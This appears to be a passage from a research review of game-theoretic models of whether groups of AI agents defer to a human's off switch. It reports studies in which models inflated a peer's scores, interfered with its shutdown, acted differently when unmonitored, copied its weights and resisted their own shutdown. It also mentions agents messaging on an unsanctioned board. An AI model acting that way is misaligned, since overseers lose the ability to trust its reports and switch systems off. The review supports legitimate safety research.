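If agent 2 cannot check a claim, it can ask another agent. How much this helps depends on how the agents' motives differ. In 2001, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. If both experts want to push the decision in the same direction, consulting both is no better than consulting only the less biased one. If they want to push it in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, although a single round of advice does not reveal everything the experts know.

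Two copies of one agent, with the same prior and evidence, would therefore be poor checks on each other. One agent that is pessimistic about campaign 2 and one that is optimistic would be more useful to a third agent, because each has reason to question the other's exaggerations.

Marco Battaglini found in 2002 that a decision-maker can sometimes learn everything from two experts, even if both are strongly biased. The decision must have at least two dimensions, such as how much to spend on advertising and when to run it. The decision-maker can then rely on each expert only for the combination of spending and timing on which that expert has no reason to mislead. The decision-maker must know how each expert is biased, and both experts must be well informed. Two agents with different incomplete evidence could honestly disagree, so the decision-maker could not tell from their reports which one,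 if either, was lying.

Computer scientists have studied a harsher version of the problem, in which some participants may tell any lie and collude. According to Halpern, the honest participants can be sure of reaching the same decision only if fewer than a third of the group are dishonest. Guarding against one liar therefore takes at least four agents. With three, an honest agent may hear from one peer that the human said "stop" and from the other that she said "continue", and be unable to tell which peer is lying. A 1980 paper proved this limit and also showed that it disappears if participants can sign their messages with signatures nobody can forge.

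The limit applies when all the agents keep to a common schedule. If messages can take any length of time, no fixed rules can guarantee agreement when even one agent might crash, because the others cannot tell a crashed agent from a slow one. Halpern notes that methods using random choices can still reach agreement with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. For a shutdown, the agents could avoid the problem by agreeing in advance to stop if they do not hear from each other, though they would then sometimes stop unnecessarily.

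### An order that reaches every agent

The human can also avoid relays by sending the order to every agent herself. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that this can help in a version of Rubinstein's game where a mediator informs both players in the same way. The players can coordinate on the better but riskier outcome if messages fail rarely enough.

Direct messages are not always better than relayed ones. The table uses the earlier payoffs for a shutdown order. Each message, including the human's message to agent 1, has an independent 1% chance of not arriving, and each agent stops if it receives the order.

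| How the order travels | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The human tells agent 1, which tells agent 2 | 3.95 |
| The human tells each agent separately | 3.92 |
| The human tells each agent, and each tells the other | 3.999 |
| One broadcast that reaches both agents or neither | 3.99 |

With honest agents, the relay does slightly better than separate messages. If the first message of a relay fails, neither agent stops, which is worth 3, while separate messages are more likely to reach only one agent, which is worth 0. But if agent 1 withholds the order, agent 2 never hears it through the relay, whereas a direct message still reaches agent 2 99% of the time. Combining direct messages with relays guards against both lost messages and withheld orders, provided the agents can recognise an order that the human did not send.

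A public announcement also creates common knowledge, as in the earlier example of the late instructor. Halpern and Moses show that this can matter even when everyone already knows what is announced. In their puzzle, at least two children have muddy foreheads, and each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. After their father publicly tells them that at least one of them is muddy, the muddy children can eventually use each other's answers to his questions to work out that they are muddy. Telling each child the same thing secretly would not have helped.

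The human could also use a public instruction to get agents to wait rather than stop. If, before going to bed, the owner in the database example told both agents to leave the change until morning, each would have good reason to expect the other to wait, without having to trust a promise from its peer. In the advertising example with estimates of 0.35 and −0.35, an announcement by the manager could make both agents confident enough to wait. With the published estimates of 0.48 and −0.48, an announcement would not be enough, because agent 1 would expect to gain by launching its campaign even if it were certain that agent 2 would obey.

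## Do current AI agents behave as these models assume?

Most current AI agents run on large language models, and nobody programs them to calculate the expected value of waiting, so experiments are needed to find out whether the theory describes them. Researchers can test at least four of its assumptions: that agents treat the human's decision as evidence about what she wants, pool their knowledge, respond to what they expect their peers to do, and report honestly.

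No one appears to have published an experiment in which several language-model agents play an off-switch game. Such a test would need two agents with separate actions, a human whose error rate the experimenters control, and a real option for the agents to wait for her decision. The experimenters could then let the agents send messages in some runs but not in others. Existing experiments test the assumptions one at a time, and most don't include a human who can approve or stop an action.

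The published two-agent model also assumes that the agents cannot communicate, which designers may be unable to guarantee. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents involved in a security incident that July had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The incident was not a controlled test, so it cannot show how the messages affected any agent's willingness to defer.

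### Do groups share what each member knows?

Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study how people share information. Each member of a group receives a private fact and a set of shared facts that favour a wrong answer. The group can find the right answer only by combining the private facts.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language-model agents. In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. The facts they all share make West City and East Town look well prepared, and include a mudslide on the trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river water is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each hold half of the evidence that a burning truck may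 block the tunnel to East Town. Together, these facts point to North Hill. The agents do not know whether their peers have different information.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models. After discussion, agents in groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, while single agents that had all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in a group and 98.1% alone with all the facts. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

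People find these tasks hard too. Li and colleagues compared human groups with GPT-4.1 agents on three of them.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

To find out where the agents went wrong, the researchers made each one disclose everything it knew at the start. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but they often failed to share them. Instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was less effective than forcing them to, with only 46.7% accuracy on the three tasks in the table.

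More discussion didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 agents did best with 15 rounds, and their accuracy fell to 13.3% with 20. Discussion also helped larger groups less, improving accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. However, groups of different sizes faced different tasks, and the researchers had only five tasks for the largest size.

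A short routine helped much more. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts in each of two rounds and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0%. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that follows the discussion, chooses the next speaker and asks for a challenge, a clarification or new evidence. The paper reports that this controller improved accuracy over fixed and unstructured discussions in tests with 12 models, and that its groups sometimes beat agents that had all the facts from the start.

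These results suggest that the earlier pooling calculations are more accurate for agents that follow a good procedure for sharing evidence than for agents left to talk freely. The HiddenBench agents tended to agree too early, based on what they all already knew, which could make them less likely to defer. Poor sharing might otherwise favour deference, because agents that learn less from each other stay more uncertain.

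For instance, suppose four agents in the normal model have a flat prior and signals with an error variance of 1, and the human has β = 1. The agents should wait if their total evidence is between −0.5 and 0.5. All four have read the same report, which gives a signal of 0.3, and each has a private signal of −0.1. The correct total is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so they should wait. If they discuss only the report and mistake four mentions of it for four independent findings, they get 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and act.

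HiddenBench does not show whether language models double count in this way, because it measures correct answers rather than confidence. It also gives the agents no human to consult. A group that chose East Town might have asked a human first if it could, so low accuracy does not show a failure to defer. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may share more information.

### How easily do agents follow a majority?

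Agents that see their peers' choices should sometimes follow them, even against their own judgement. Suppose an agent and seven peers answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 75% of the time. If all seven peers disagree with the agent, the odds are 729 to 1 that they are right. Because conformity can be correct, the more useful experiments show what makes an agent conform and whether that is related to evidence.

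Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered after six other agents. The researchers took the questions that a model had answered correctly alone and counted how often it got them wrong in the group. For the largest models in five families, the averages were:

- 23.5% when all the peers gave the same wrong answer;
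- 31.3% when the peers had answered correctly in earlier rounds and then gave a wrong answer;
- 47.2% when the peers had answered wrongly in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer.

In the last test, the models often rejected an answer they would have given on their own. It is reasonable to trust a peer less after it makes mistakes, but the models also gave up their own correct judgement. An agent with this habit might ignore a genuine shutdown order because an unreliable peer passed it on.

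The language models tested, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old. Larger ones tended to be more independent. Across the tests that included a history of earlier rounds, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model kept its correct answers 19.6% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter version kept them 57.6% of the time.

A more recent experiment separates the effect of evidence from that of group loyalty. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions along with the answers of seven peers, who all gave the same wrong answer. They then told each model that it belonged to the same group as those peers or to a different one. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or "blue" and "green". The table shows how often models switched from the answer they gave alone to the peers' wrong one, averaged over the three kinds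 of group.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Model answers at once | Model reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Peers without group labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Peers from the model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Peers from another group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The colours are the clearest case because they carry no information about who is right, so an agent that treated its peers' answers purely as evidence would have ignored the colours. Models that answered immediately followed a majority of their own colour 16.4% of the time and a majority of the other colour only 4.2% of the time.

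Soffer and colleagues also added a peer that gave the correct answer. In the classic experiments with people, one such ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. The ally had little effect on the models when it belonged to the same group as the majority. When the majority came from the models' own group and the ally came from another, the models followed the wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time instead of 16.7%. In an off-switch game, a dissenter from another company's model family could therefore make the other agents more likely to follow a mistaken majority.

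One small model distorts these averages because it conformed 40.8% of the time when peers had no labels, and less often under every group label. Without it, the average for unlabelled peers would fall from 13.3% to about 10.8%, and the models' preference for their own group would be somewhat stronger. When the models reasoned before answering, the average differences between groups were too small to be statistically significant, although a small effect of the colours remained. Agents that reason before they act should therefore be less vulnerable than models that answer immediately.

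The comparison between AI systems and humans is the most relevant to deference. Models adopted the wrong answer 17.4% of the time when it came from AI peers and 11.8% of the time when it came from humans. The rate for humans did not differ significantly from the rate for unlabelled peers, so the models favoured AI peers without clearly discounting humans. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to humans may have prevented such a discount, or that the models assumed unlabelled peers were human. However, the humans were fellow participants in the study, whom the model did not serve and who could not switch it off.

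In both conformity experiments, models saw answers their peers had already given. In the two-agent off-switch game, an agent must instead predict whether a peer will act and work out what its own action would then add. We can therefore infer little from these results about whether language models would launch a campaign to pre-empt a peer.

### When a model has to report on another model

Honest reporting matters most when a human relies on one agent to tell her about another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino, Siu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if completed as instructed. Nobody asked them to protect the other model, which the researchers call the peer.

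A follow-up by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, sets out the six scenarios. All of them took place at a fictional company:

- In two scenarios, the model graded the peer's financial results or scored its answers. The company would shut down a peer that failed, and an honest assessment would fail it.
- One scenario added access to the settings that controlled the shutdown, and the researchers checked whether the model left them alone.
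- In another, the model had to score the peer and shut it down if it failed. The researchers compared runs in which the model believed that people were monitoring it with runs in which it did not.
- In the last two, the model did maintenance on a server that the company was about to retire. The peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, were due for deletion with the server.

The model also had a record of its history with the peer, which consisted of 47 rounds of economic games about trust and cooperation. A cooperative peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a mixed one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1. The researchers chose these games because the games were unrelated to the task.

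A model might give a high score because it grades leniently or badly. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often it inflated scores when failure meant shutdown, and subtracted how often it did so when the company had no shutdown policy. If a model inflated 60% of scores with the policy and 10% without it, for example, the measured effect would be 50 percentage points. They used a similar subtraction for monitored and unmonitored runs.

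Potter and colleagues found that all eight models sometimes protected the peer, whether by misreporting results, interfering with the shutdown, behaving differently when they believed nobody was watching, or saving the peer's weights. They protected cooperative peers more, at rates that reached 99% but were typically lower. They also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. Models resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present.

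These results conflict with the assumption that agents report honestly. Agents that share the human's payoff and a common prior have no reason to mislead her, but a model that inflates a peer's score withholds the evidence she needs to decide whether to switch that peer off. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this behaviour, because it concerns how one agent treats another.

### Did the experiment create the behaviour?

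Critics suspect that the set-up produced these results. A web article, *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, relays an objection reported by Axios that the models may have recognised the scenarios as simulations. The models may also have been playing a part, continuing a story about a loyal colleague with a trust score of 9.5 as a novelist would. Fortune reported that Google DeepMind researchers had traced much of the earlier evidence of self-preservation to prompts that stressed the importance of a goal.

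Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention preservation and that the models learned about the peer from documents. By this account, the researchers did not ask for the behaviour, but a document can also suggest a role for a model to play. The web article quotes Yujin Potter as saying that the team "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". A human overseer receives the same false report whether a model is loyal, acting out a story or following a pattern from its training. The motive matters more for predicting whether the behaviour would occur elsewhere and for choosing how to prevent it.

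In the follow-up, the researchers varied the set-up to test several other explanations.

| Possible explanation | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| The company is obviously fictional | They used the name of the model's real developer |
| The trust games encourage loyalty | They replaced them with chats about subjects such as weather and travel |
| Models protect only their own kind | They used peers from other model families, or an invented one |
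| The instructions encourage independent action | They removed those instructions |
| Models save any file that looks valuable | They replaced the peer's weights with a larger, newer customer database |

The researchers also reproduced the behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools people use to run agents on real files. In 16 of these runs, the agent discovered that the supposed weights were almost entirely zeros. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result, but called for more realistic tests because agents are getting better at detecting simulations.

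The instructions about independent action also discouraged or removed the equivalent of waiting in the off-switch game. In the default set-up, the researchers told the model that it could not ask for clarification and ended the instructions with assurances such as "You do not need permission to complete an assigned task." They used similar wording in the Gemini CLI and OpenCode tests. We therefore cannot tell from the experiments whether a model with doubts about shutting down a peer would have preferred to ask. This does not excuse a false grade, because the model could still follow the instructions or refuse the task.

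### Clear orders and a choice between a peer and a person

A model that saves a peer's weights might be trying to help the company, since weights are expensive to produce and a careful employee might hesitate to delete them. In that case, the model would be mistaken about what the human wanted, and deference should correct that kind of mistake.

To test this, the follow-up made the instructions explicit, either in the company's policy or in the user's request. In the grading task, for example, the new policy required grades to match the financial data exactly. In the server tasks, it stated that the company no longer needed the files, including model weights. An agent that treated such statements as evidence about the human's wishes would have little uncertainty left about the task. The follow-up concludes in its full title that models resist the shutdown of other models "in defiance of user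 instructions". Clear instructions could still reduce the behaviour without ending it.

Another test made the model choose between a peer and a human partner, Sarah Chen. Both had a trust score of 9.5 after 47 rounds. The model had to clear a server that held the peer's weights and a file important to Chen, and the backup server had room for only one. Her file was a research dataset in one version and personal documents, including visa and tax papers, in another. The researchers added a third version after some models found a way to save both.

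This test measures how a model ranks a peer against a person. It is weaker evidence about deference, because Chen cannot approve or stop the model's choice. A model could save her file every time and still bypass her when she wanted to switch off an agent, and one that sometimes saved the peer might have left the decision to her if it could have asked.

### Why protecting a peer differs from losing the incentive to defer

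In the off-switch game, an agent cares only about the human's payoff, so it stops deferring when it expects her decision to lower that payoff. An agent that protects a peer behaves as if the peer's survival were valuable in itself, whatever the human wants.

An agent that values a peer's survival may bypass the human even if she always decides correctly. Suppose that keeping the peer running is worth either 1 or −1 to her, with equal probability, and that shutting it down is worth 0. The agent can keep the peer running without asking, or wait for her decision. If it cares only about her payoff, it expects 0 from acting and 0.5 from waiting, so it waits. If it also gains b whenever the peer survives, it expects b from acting and 0.5 + 0.5b from waiting, so it bypasses her if b is greater than 1.

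She makes no mistakes in this example, so neither better judgement nor more evidence about what she wants would help. An agent that was certain the peer was worth −1 to her would still protect it if b were greater than 1, whereas an agent without the extra motive would let her switch it off. So although a more reliable human can restore an agent's incentive to ask, an attachment to peers has to be prevented or removed in training, or contained by controls that do not depend on the agent's cooperation.

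Experimenters could separate off-switch reasoning from attachment to a peer by varying how reliable the human is while keeping the peer's history the same. If models protected the peer less when the human made fewer mistakes, they would be behaving more like off-switch agents. The existing experiments varied the peer's history. Models protected cooperative peers more, which fits attachment but does not rule out other explanations. For example, a model might take a high trust score as a sign that the peer is useful to the company and conclude that shutting it down would be a mistake.

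Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, also distinguishes protecting peers from a model's attempts to preserve itself. But models can resist shutdown even when no peer is involved. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that some models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown to finish a simple task, and that the wording and position of the instruction to allow shutdown affected how often they did so. An agent in an off-switch game would give that instruction the same weight wherever it appeared, unless its position revealed something about what the human wanted.

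## Which designs could keep a group of agents deferring?

To keep a group of agents deferring, Agrawal and colleagues suggest dividing work so that the combined value of the agents' actions is close to the sum of their separate values, rewarding agents for their effects on one another, or giving them an explicit incentive to wait together. They leave these ideas to future research, so the calculations below are new unless a source is named.

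### Dividing the work

When values add up exactly, each agent does what it would do alone, but agents can still defer when the values don't quite add up. In the earlier example with a fixed bonus for acting together, if β = 1, an agent with μ = 0.4 and σ = 1 still waits when its peer acts as long as the bonus is at most 0.1. If the human is more careful and β falls to 0.5, the agent waits with a bonus of up to 0.6. A designer can therefore divide the work less perfectly when the human is more careful.

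In the advertising example, the campaigns interact because they share a budget. If the firm gave each campaign a full budget of its own, the values would add up and both agents would narrowly choose to wait, but this would be expensive. A cheaper plan would reserve 40% of the existing budget for campaign 1 and 60% for campaign 2, whether or not both run. The values would still add up, but agent 1 would expect 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.19 from its campaign, with a variance of 0.16. That mean is above its limit for waiting, which would be 0.08, so it would launch without asking. Agent 2 would do the same, because its mean would be 0.29 and its limit 0.18.

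The cheaper plan fails because it reduces the value at stake. Halving an action's value halves the mean but divides the variance, and with it the limit, by four. Splitting a task among agents lowers the limit less if the values of the parts are independent. Suppose an action has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 1, and two agents each get half of it. If both halves succeed or fail together, each has a mean of 0.2, a variance of 0.25 and a limit of 0.125, so the agents act. If the values of the halves are independent, each has the same mean but a variance of 0.5 and a limit of 0.25, so the agents wait.

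When a task can't be divided, such as moving a database and adapting the website that uses it, a designer could let a single agent propose both actions as a package. With agent 1's beliefs, the package of two campaigns has a mean of −0.10 and a limit of 0.26, so the agent would ask. But the manager could no longer choose just one campaign, so agent 1 would expect 0.07 from asking about the package, compared with 0.39 when both agents wait separately.

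### Changing the rewards

Rewarding agents for their effects on one another matters most when they have separate goals. An agent rewarded only for its own campaign's profit has no reason to avoid taking money from the other campaign. In the published game, the agents already share the human's payoff, so their rewards already include these effects.

Rewarding each agent for its marginal contribution would not help there either. This reward subtracts what the human would have received with that agent switched off. The agent cannot influence that amount, so its best move stays the same, and both advertising agents would still launch.

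In the advertising example, a bonus of 0.1 for each agent that waits makes waiting the best move whatever the other agent does. A designer can also calculate a large enough bonus without knowing the agents' beliefs. The noisy human makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, so letting her choose between two outcomes loses at most about 0.28β on average, compared with always picking the better one. With four outcomes, the largest possible average loss is about 0.60β, so a bonus of 0.61β is enough to make two agents wait, whatever they believe and however their values combine.

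This guarantee depends on the formula for her mistakes. If she chose at random 10% of the time, she could lose any amount on a sufficiently important decision, so no fixed bonus would always be enough. The bonus also rewards asking, so an agent could collect it ten times by splitting one proposal into ten, or by proposing things that nobody needs.

### Acting only when every agent agrees

A group rule can help when any one of several agents could take the same action. The majority vote described earlier weakens the unilateralist's curse. Under a stricter rule, the group acts only if all five agents would act, and otherwise asks the human.

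Suppose again that each agent's estimate has an error variance of 1 and that an agent favours acting when its estimate is above 0.5. An agent favours an action worth −0.3 about 21% of the time, so all five favour it in 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%, of cases. If the action is worth 1, all five favour it in about 16% of cases. The table also shows the results when a human with β = 1 decides the remaining cases.

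| Who can bypass the human | Harmful action bypasses her | Harmful action goes ahead in total | Good action bypasses her | Good action goes ahead in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | 70% | 83% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| A majority | 7% | 46% | 83% | 95% |
| All five together | 0.04% | 43% | 16% | 77% |
| Nobody | 0% | 43% | 0% | 73% |

The unanimity rule almost always preserves the human's chance to decide, but it can't improve her decision, and she approves the harmful action 43% of the time when asked. A majority vote allows only slightly more harm and considerably more good. With β = 0.1, she would approve the harmful action only about 5% of the time, which would make leaving decisions to her much more attractive.

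Requiring unanimity also makes the group question the human often. With ten agents, the group would ask about the action worth 1 in 97.5% of cases. It would ask less often about clearly beneficial actions, since five agents would all favour an action worth 3 about 97% of the time.

The 0.04% figure assumes independent errors. If the five agents are copies that always make the same mistake, the harmful action bypasses the human 21% of the time, as it would with one agent. If four are copies and the fifth is independent, the figure is 4.5%.

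It also assumes that each agent votes on its own estimate, which a calculating agent might not do. An agent's vote matters only if the other four vote to act, because otherwise the group asks anyway. But four votes to act are strong evidence that the action is good. With a flat prior, an agent whose own estimate is −1 could reason that the other four estimates add up to at least 2, so the total is at least 1, which is above the limit of 0.5. It should then vote to act despite its doubts.

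If all five agents reason this way and use the same cut-off, they are in equilibrium when each votes to act on any estimate above about −0.94. The harmful action then bypasses the human 22% of the time, and the good one 88%. The agents are still trying to help her, but their votes now pool their evidence, and the rule no longer leaves her most of the decisions. To get the 0.04%, a designer would have to train agents to vote on their own estimates and ignore what the other votes would imply.

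The unanimity rule works well even if one faulty agent always votes to act. If the other agents vote on their own estimates, the group takes the harmful action without asking the human 0.2% of the time, compared with 20% under a majority vote. An agent that always votes to ask is a nuisance but takes no decisions away from the human. The rule fails completely if an agent can ignore the vote, so the action needs a lock that opens only when all five agents approve.

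*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related algorithm for choosing answers from several language models. It draws a candidate answer from a randomly chosen model, then checks how likely each model is to give that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts nothing after a fixed number of rounds, it abstains.

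For example, suppose one of five models would give a harmful answer half the time, while the other four would each give it 0.1% of the time. With s = 3, the algorithm accepts that answer about 1% of the times it comes up. A smaller s makes the output safer but makes the algorithm abstain more often. The algorithm doesn't consult a human when it abstains, though a designer could add that step.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that this protection becomes much weaker if an adversary controls the unsafe models. It proposes tracking acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and excluding models that appear unsafe for the task. For off-switch agents, a similar rule would have to avoid excluding the one dissenter that was right.

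### Agents that put deference first

Under all these designs, an agent can still have a reason to bypass the human once it is sure enough of her wishes. Nayebi removes this reason by giving the agent five goals in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these goals, with weights far enough apart that lower goals cannot outweigh higher ones. If task rewards lie between −1 and 1 and any irreversible step carries a penalty of 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting earns 7 from the first goal, while acting or switching off earns −7, a difference of 14. By waiting, the agent could lose at most 8 on truthfulness, 3 on irreversible effects and 2 on its task, or 13 in total. It therefore waits no matter how certain it is or how often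 the human makes mistakes.

Nayebi proves this for one agent, but the comparison doesn't depend on what a peer does, as long as waiting never makes the off switch harder to use. A first weight of 10 would also cover cases where it does. An agent with these goals would not launch a campaign to pre-empt a peer. Because the first goal applies to every action, the agent would also have to ask before saving a peer's weights, and supervising it could be exhausting.

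An agent with these goals still defers when its peers lack the guarantee, but the group as a whole may not. In the advertising example, both agents wait if only agent 1 has these goals, but agent 1 still launches if only agent 2 has them. This is the same result as when one agent visibly waits first. A designer who can change only one agent therefore has to choose the right one. If any of five agents can take a harmful action worth −0.3, giving four of them these goals reduces the chance that at least one bypasses the human from 70% to 21%.

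Nayebi also considers an agent that creates others over many rounds. In this theorem, a new agent inherits all five goals by definition, so the result does not cover independent peers. A designer also cannot always check what an unfamiliar peer will do. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

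The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker than the one for a single round. It allows for errors in learning the goals and in planning, but its conditions hold only for a very short-sighted agent. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is how much the agent values a reward next round compared with the same reward now. The margin for irreversible effects is at most the fourth weight, and the sum is more than 4.5 times that weight, so γ must be below 0.1. The bound on the chance of failure also grows quickly, multiplying the error by more than a billion over ten rounds.

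Even perfect deference doesn't ensure a good outcome. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can leave the human worse off on average. Nayebi rules this out for a single round by assuming that the human always stops an action with a lower expected value than shutting down, and that shutting down is not itself harmful on average. A human with β = 1 does not meet the first condition. With several agents, she would also need to notice when two proposals that are harmless separately would be harmful together.

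Nayebi called the framework "implementable" in an earlier version of the paper. The 2026 version says it is not a ready-made solution for current language models and that researchers still need ways to teach models the five goals.

A narrower approach gives priority only to shutdown orders. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that obeying such an order should count infinitely more than any task, so that no amount of useful work could justify evading it. The agent can still act when nobody has told it to stop. In a group, the designer would have to specify whether the priority covers orders to other agents. Otherwise, an agent might obey its own shutdown order but interfere with another agent's.

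### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to remove the motive for resisting shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* recounts his proof that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and that an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. An agent with enough preferences between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these two.

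His proposal is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens in one possible run of the agent. A POST agent prefers collecting ten coins in a run of 20 steps to collecting five coins in 20 steps, but it has no preference between a run of 20 steps and one of 40, whatever each contains. This lack of preference differs from valuing the two runs equally, because an agent that valued them equally would have a reason to stay on if the longer run offered one extra coin.

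*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this behaviour in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could extend the game by moving onto a button. The training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible given the game's length, and for choosing each available length equally often. They learned to do both almost perfectly. Grid worlds are much simpler than the settings where language-model agents work, so this shows that the training can succeed but not that it will scale.

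POST addresses resistance to shutdown but does not make an agent ask before acting. An agent that will run for 20 steps whether it acts or waits can still prefer launching a campaign now to waiting for the manager. A designer would need to give it another reason to defer on individual actions.

A POST agent's attitude to its own shutdown doesn't depend on whether its peers have the same attitude. But the proposal doesn't obviously prevent the agent from protecting a peer. Suppose a POST agent will run for 20 steps and expects ten coins if a peer stays on to help, but six if the human switches the peer off. Both runs last 20 steps, so the agent prefers the one in which the peer stays on.

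Measuring the length of the whole group's run wouldn't fix this, because the group would still run for 20 steps after the peer had stopped. A stricter version would allow preferences only between outcomes that match in how long each agent runs. The agent would then have no preference about the peer's shutdown either. Researchers would still have to show that agents trained this way cooperate usefully, because the number of combinations of run lengths grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has five possible run lengths, two agents have 25 combinations and five agents have 3,125.

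Choosing lengths at random can also cause mismatches. If each of two agents independently has a 50% chance of stopping early, then half the time one stops while the other continues. In the earlier shutdown example, where a mismatch is worth 0, this would lower the average payoff to 1.75.

### The Oversight Game with more than one agent

Overman and Bayati leave the agent unchanged and add a control layer around it. At each step, the layer chooses either to "play", which carries out the agent's action, or to "ask". At the same time, the human chooses either to "trust" or to "oversee". She can step in only if the layer chooses "ask" and she chooses "oversee".

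Their main guarantee requires a potential game, in which a single function applies to all players, and whenever one player alone changes its plan, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the function does. The guarantee also requires that the human gain no separate benefit from the agent asking more often. A designer can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the human the same reward, which subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. This requires the designer to specify which actions are unsafe.

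In one test, the researchers trained an agent to cross a grid and then placed lava in its path. With penalties of 50 for stepping into lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, the two players learned to avoid lava completely, and they intervened in about 28% of steps. The simulated human could only pick random moves that avoided immediate danger.

In a second test, on 144 scenarios where an assistant used software tools, the agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. A second language model played the human, so the result shows that two models can learn to coordinate this way, but tests with people are still needed.

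The players can also fail to coordinate. At a step that would certainly lead into lava, the payoff is −50 if the agent plays and the human trusts. It falls to −50.1 if only the agent switches to asking or only the human switches to overseeing, so "play" and "trust" is an equilibrium, even though asking and overseeing together would give −0.2. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe equilibrium exists, but their proof considers only changes of strategy that keep the group safe. A small chance of oversight is enough to escape the bad equilibrium, since the agent should ask if the human is overseeing with a probability above 0.2%.

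Overman and Bayati point out that potential games can include any number of players, but they leave the case of several agents to future work. Their theorem covers one agent changing its behaviour at one step while everything else stays fixed. Suppose two agents share responsibility for a risky operation. If either asks, the human will check and catch the danger. Each request carries a penalty of 0.1, so the total is −0.2 if both ask. If only one stops asking, the total rises to −0.1, but if both stop at once, it falls to −50. A guarantee for groups would have to cover such simultaneous changes.

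It would also have to handle agents with different beliefs. A shared reward makes a potential game if the players assess it in the same way, but the advertising agents do not. Starting with both campaigns launched, agent 1 could scrap its campaign, then agent 2 could scrap its own, then agent 1 could relaunch, and then agent 2 could relaunch. In a potential game, the changes in the moving agent's expected payoff would add up to zero, because both campaigns end up launched again. Here they add up to 0.19. Overman and Bayati prove a weaker guarantee for small differences in the players' rewards, but the loss it permits accumulates over time. If each player's private reward is at most 0.01 per step and γ = 0.99, the human could lose up to 4 when the agent gains from asking less.

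Finally, the layer has to control every agent that can do harm, because an agent outside it can act without asking the human.

### What forced deference can lose

An agent that always defers will sometimes let an error-prone human make a mistake it could have prevented. Milli and colleagues' argument for overruling a mistaken human, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) also recounts, therefore counts against forced deference. In the earlier normal model with β = 1, forcing nine agents with independent errors to defer would lose an average of 0.17 per decision compared with letting them pool their evidence and decide.

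Carey replied that the agents' model may be wrong. Suppose, keeping the same numbers, that the agents share a fault that occasionally makes them take an action worth −50, which even this human would almost certainly stop. Forced deference is then better if the fault occurs more than about once in 300 decisions. For a human with β = 0.1, forced deference is better even if the fault never occurs, because she earns 0.39 on her own.

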